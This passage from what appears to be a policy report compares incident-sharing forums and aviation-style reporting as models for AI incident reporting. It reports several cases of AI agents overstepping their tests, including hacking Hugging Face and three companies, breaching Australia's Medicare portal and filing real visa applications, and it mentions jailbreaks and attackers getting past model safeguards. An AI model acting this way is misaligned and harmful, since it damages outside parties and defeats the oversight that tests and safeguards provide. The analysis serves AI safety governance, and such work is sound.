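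Shutting out the makers of open models could also deprive defenders of help. After OpenAI's models compromised part of Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face investigated with an open-weight model because the safeguards on the leading closed models blocked the forensic work. Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, told the UN roundtable that he thought the model came from China. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face said that using open models had been faster and cheaper, and had kept the company's secrets on its own machines.

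American developers have reasons to keep Chinese competitors out of their own forum, where they reportedly share information about Chinese companies copying their models. But when attackers use a Chinese developer's model, the developer needs to know which version they used, what they used it for and how they got past its safeguards. This doesn't require the victim's name, the details of an account or how investigators found the attackers. Hugging Face could pass the information on, since it signed the Paris Declaration and distributes Chinese models. It could also remove altered copies from its own site, though not from the computers of people who had already downloaded them.

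## What the cases share and the conditions for a forum on AI

Nine cases can't prove a general rule, but they differ enough to show what helped members act on a warning.

| Case | Convener | Members | What starts an exchange | Legal protection | Power to act | Outside scrutiny | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker Working Group | Volunteers, helped by ICANN and Microsoft | Researchers, companies, address registries | The worm's daily list of addresses | None | Registries block addresses | A commissioned history; sinkhole logs | Largely contained two versions; the clean-up failed |
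| EU Internet Forum | European Commission | Ministers, Europol, platforms | A referral or crisis alert | Exceptions to the EU's law on access to documents | Platforms remove content | Document requests; the Ombudsman | Continues beside a 2021 law |
| Aqaba Process and Christchurch Call | Jordan; New Zealand and France | Governments, platforms | A round of talks; an attack | None known | Each participant acts alone | None for Aqaba; an advisory network for the Call | Both continue, the Call under a foundation |
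| GIFCT | Member companies | 39 members at the end of 2025 | A new hash or an attack | A private agreement | Platforms remove content | Yearly reports; commissioned reviews | 28 activations in 2026 by 10 November |
| US election meetings | FBI and CISA | Agencies, platforms | A lead on a foreign operation | None specific | Platforms remove accounts | Courts; an inspector general | FBI meetings stopped in 2023; its task force closed in 2025 |
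| US sharing centres (ISACs) | Each industry | Companies in that industry | A member's report of an attack | The 2015 Act, when in force | Members block programs and addresses | Audits of the government's own programme | Industry centres operate; no opening announced for the AI centre |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six AI developers | The same six | A jailbreak, threat or dangerous capability | A private agreement; perhaps the 2015 Act | Each developer changes its own model | None | In use, but publishes no figures |
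| White House channel | White House | Officials and six companies | A disclosure or a meeting | None announced | Companies fix their own models | Mostly the press | Voluntary deadlines up to 31 January 2027 |
| International channels | Governments and non-profits | Institutes, companies, experts | A scheduled meeting or joint test | None in common | Little of their own | Published summaries and declarations | Shared test methods; no joint alarm |

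### Seven conditions

A forum seems to work better when its members face one narrow threat. The Conficker volunteers were fighting a single worm. The Aqaba Process has shifted its focus from online propaganda to West Africa to drones, and outsiders cannot identify any warning passed through it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if a forum's purpose is vague, an important message can be missed because nobody is responsible for receiving it.

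But a narrow forum can miss a threat from outside it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for incident reporting to cover open models and agent tools as well as the leading developers. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that a worm could run on publicly available models and change its approach from one machine to another. Defenders could predict Conficker because every copy contained the same formula. A worm that adapts might have no such formula, and incident responders would probably see it before any AI developer did.

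Members also need information they can exchange safely. GIFCT's hashes meet this condition, since a hash doesn't reveal the video or the user who posted it. The Frontier Model Forum has nothing similar for dangerous capabilities. If a developer explains how its testers got a model to break into a network, anyone who reads the explanation learns how to get a model to do the same.

Whoever receives the warning must be able to act on it. The registries could block Conficker's addresses themselves, whereas the government AI institutes can test a model but can't make its developer fix it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) found that no US agency was clearly responsible for some of the newer risks, such as models that deceive people or act autonomously. The federal guidance of October 2026 names three agencies to receive reports about AI agents,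 but the Frontier Model Forum points out that an office that can receive a report can't necessarily act on it.

The evidence on legal protection is mixed. Companies in the ISACs have the most protection, yet participation in the government's automated programme fell by 65 per cent while the 2015 Act was in force. The Conficker group had none and still cooperated. But Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits. Protection probably matters most when members have to describe their own failures, which the Conficker volunteers rarely did. The White House asks for such descriptions through its channel but has announced no protection. By contrast, India's 2025 guidelines attach no threat of penalty to reports to a national incident database, according to *Mapping General-Purpose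 AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

Comparing Europol with the FBI makes it easier to judge written limits on official requests. Europol publishes its procedure for referring posts to platforms, which decide how to respond. The FBI had no specific policy for about six years, then wrote one and classified it. Europol's referrals continue, while a lawsuit stopped the FBI's meetings. American free-speech law and a change of government account for much of this difference, and campaigners objected to Europol's procedure too. For AI, the limits would have to cover requests to leave an account open as well as to close one. In the hospital case, police might want the forty accounts left open so that they could identify the group, and the developer would need to know whether it could refuse.

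Outside review of the FBI's work found things that members had not made public. The inspector general found, for example, that the bureau had sent platforms hashtags that Americans might also be using. No outsider has examined the Frontier Model Forum's exchanges in this way. *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies the criminologists' term "dark figure", which refers to crimes that never enter the record, to AI incidents that developers don't disclose. Transluce, a research group, compiled its own data and moved the date of the earliest known agent activity back from May to March 2026, and possibly to November 2025. Reviewers would need the agents' logs as well as the companies' summaries. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) had to rely on published accounts of two OpenAI incidents because the full records were not available.

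None of the nine forums began with a fixed path to formal rules. The EU Internet Forum came closest, since the Commission proposed a binding law less than three years after the Forum's formal launch. The Christchurch Call has remained voluntary, so its advisers could only protest when they thought governments and companies had broken their promises.

Some formal rules for AI already exist, but most known incidents fall below their harm thresholds. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, conclude that no AI breakout has clearly met California's threshold, and that the New York and Illinois laws due in 2027 use essentially the same definition. California's clause on deception can cover an event before anyone is hurt, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out, but only in narrow circumstances.

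In the EU, the fastest way for a near-miss to reach the AI Office is through an update to the developer's own safety documents, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Even then, the update happens only if the developer has reason to think the event materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Reporting near-misses therefore depends mostly on voluntary channels for now. A forum could set a date for deciding which kinds should become reportable by law, and an international pilot for incident reporting could provide evidence for that decision. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed such a pilot at a virtual leaders' meeting on 28 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

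### Where the comparison with online harms fails

Nobody can search for copies of an agent's misconduct the way a platform can search its own service for copies of a terrorist video. When Anthropic's model filed real visa applications, the evidence was a sequence of steps in the logs. A practice form had failed to load, and the model could reach the real one. Another developer could learn from a description of that fault, but it would have to work out whether its own tests had the same weakness.

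*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that reports use standard categories instead of narrative. A report on the visa case might contain only "agent under test", "outside website" and "practice system unavailable". Each category must be broad enough to cover several reports, or readers will recognise the company. But broad categories leave out details that engineers need. This is a particular problem for AI, which has so few leading developers that members could often guess who had reported what.

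Unlike a platform that reports a video of someone else's crime, the developer may also have caused the incident by mistake, as when its agent escapes from a test. Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

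OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting until its investigation was complete. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports. That is true of a full explanation, but Australia could have started checking the portal without knowing why the agent had attacked it. Wei and Heim suggest a sensible compromise for severe incidents: the company sends a brief notice soon after discovery and adds the details later. A forum with an up-to-date list of contacts would also have given OpenAI somewhere better to send the first notice.

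A warning about AI can also help competitors. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) says that information about risks is hard to separate from information about how a company builds its models. For instance, a new technique for making a model follow its developer's intentions reduces risk but also improves the product. Leaks are also more serious, because a stolen jailbreak works until developers block it, whereas a stolen list of hashes would be of little use to a terrorist. Wei and Heim note that companies can often patch security flaws, while a safety problem may be harder to fix in the model itself.

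### How aviation encourages people to report

For fifty years, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes without much fear of punishment. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds, began on 15 April 1976, after the crash of TWA Flight 514. It now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*. The FAA's official guidance, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), invites reports of actual and potential safety problems.

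A report works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else who saw or took part in an unsafe event writes to NASA. To qualify for limited immunity, the person must do so within ten days.
2. NASA's staff analyse the report and remove the names. According to the FAA, it may not ask NASA for information that could identify anyone involved, and NASA may not release it.
3. NASA passes the important lessons to the authorities and the public.
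4. If the FAA later takes action over the same event, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty.

The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime or an accident, according to Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*. If AI had the same rule, a company that found and closed an open internet connection before a test could qualify. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably count as an accident and get no waiver.

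This still leaves most of what an industry can learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody. By another estimate, near-misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody knows whether the ratio for AI is similar.

Copying the system has proved difficult, and a neutral host is not enough to make it succeed. American railways have had a version, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective.

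Wei and Heim doubt that AI would be an easier fit. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical data. Other voluntary aviation programmes rely on labour unions, which AI companies almost entirely lack. A close relationship between the regulator and the industry helped in aviation, but in AI it could also let large developers influence the rules. Hiding the identity of one company among six would also be harder than hiding one pilot among the many who report to NASA.

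Incident reporting can be compulsory without being punitive. The International Civil Aviation Organization's rules require no-blame investigations of near-misses, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). The EU combines compulsory and voluntary reporting of aviation incidents, removes identifying details and protects people who report honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* takes this as evidence that a law can require reports without punishing the people who make them.

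### When silence pays: an invented example

Suppose six developers belong to a forum, and each has found one fault in its test systems that the others may share. The figures here are invented. A warning saves each company that receives it $4 million. A company that reports a fault runs a 10 per cent risk that the report will reach a regulator, a customer or a lawyer and cost the company $100 million, so the expected cost of reporting a fault is $10 million.

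If all six speak, each receives five warnings worth $20 million in total and gains $10 million after the expected cost. If nobody speaks, they all gain nothing. But a company that stays silent while the others speak gets the full $20 million.

If a safe harbour and careful removal of names cut the risk of exposure to 1 per cent, the expected cost of speaking falls to $1 million.

| What the developer does | Without protection | With protection |
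|---|---|---|
| Speaks when nobody else does | Loses $10 million | Loses $1 million |
| Speaks when all five others do | Gains $10 million | Gains $19 million |
| Stays silent when all five others speak | Gains $20 million | Gains $20 million |
| Stays silent when nobody speaks | Gains nothing | Gains nothing |

In both columns, a company does better by staying silent, whatever the others do. Protection reduces what a company loses by speaking, but the company still gains nothing, because its warning benefits the other five.

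The result changes if the forum sends warnings only to members that contribute. Without protection, a company then gains by speaking if at least three other members do too, since their three warnings are worth $12 million to it and speaking costs $10 million. With protection, one other member is enough. The first company to speak still loses $1 million until another follows, but the convener could prevent this loss by having all six members submit a report on the same day.

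The risk of discovery by outsiders also affects whether a company reports a fault. Suppose that being caught hiding a fault costs $150 million and that reporting it first avoids this loss. Even if the company gets nothing in return for its report, reporting then costs less than hiding the fault when the chance of discovery is above about 7 per cent without protection, or 0.7 per cent with it. Outside investigators can therefore make companies more candid even if they find only a small share of the faults.

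### Designs for AI

The main proposals for AI give companies different reasons to make the first report. Kolt and colleagues rely on reciprocity. Developers would report risks, incidents and safeguards to governments, independent experts and other developers, but a developer would receive these reports only if it contributed its own. Details of how a company builds and uses its models would go only to governments. A start-up with nothing to contribute would get no warning, even though its users might face the same danger. A forum could reduce this problem by sending urgent warnings to everyone and reserving the fuller reports for contributors.

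O'Brien and colleagues adapt a practice from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. A "finder", such as a developer or outside tester, would report a dangerous capability to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond. If testers found that an unreleased model was good at breaking into networks, defenders could use it to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In the hospital case, this might have protected the hospitals before the forty accounts opened.

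This design depends partly on compulsory reports. O'Brien and colleagues asked Congress to strengthen the reporting requirements, which were then based on an executive order by President Biden. President Trump has since revoked that order.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends extending compulsory reporting to near-misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends trial safe harbours for early and candid reports, rules on which data developers must preserve, and follow-up checks that developers have fixed the fault. A legal duty requires every developer to report, which solves the problem of who speaks first.

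The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, prefers voluntary channels for near-misses. GovAI's main evidence against relying on voluntary action is that the public learned of the 2026 incidents piecemeal, from company statements, outside research, victims and government testers. But the Forum's members may have warned each other privately, and without figures from the Forum it is hard to judge which side is right.

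*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) favours a dedicated body such as an AI-focused ISAC. Members might pay fees and have to report certain incidents in return for the benefits. The more than 20 leaders and experts consulted for the paper ranked information sharing second in importance among the priorities for AI security and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. The paper discloses that several recommendations could bring Irregular business, but its examples mainly concern testing, auditing and standards, not information sharing.

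Wei and Heim offer a framework for choosing among such designs. It asks seven questions:

- Is the purpose to learn or to hold companies to account?
- Who sends reports, and who receives them?
- Do they concern safety, security or people's rights?
- Must harm have occurred?
- Is reporting compulsory?
- Who knows the reporter's identity?
- What happens afterwards?

The answers often conflict, so Wei and Heim think a country may need several systems. In the hospital case, that could mean a confidential channel for the jailbreak and a separate report to police about the group. But too many systems are a burden. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have imposed at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

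| Design | Who receives reports | Is reporting compulsory? | Reason to speak first |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | A government coordinator, then defenders | Partly | A legal duty, where one applies |
| Kolt and colleagues | Governments, contributing developers, experts | No, but only contributors receive reports | Access to others' reports |
| Wei and Heim | Different bodies for different purposes | For severe harm, with voluntary channels beside it | Confidentiality and limits on liability |
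| GovAI | Authorities, with lessons passed to the industry | Yes, including near-misses | A legal duty and trial safe harbours |
| Gekker and colleagues | A dedicated sharing centre | Possibly, as a condition of membership | The benefits of membership |

Money could provide another incentive. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer owned by the developers it covers. Members would review each other's incidents with their own money at stake, which would give each a reason to ask what had gone wrong at a competitor.

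GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near-misses, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a dedicated agency for this. The closest American model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but has no power to regulate. According to Wei and Heim, outside parties can take part in its investigations and have a reason to cooperate because they gain access to the findings. OpenAI allowed outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but GovAI says the limited scope of such voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered.
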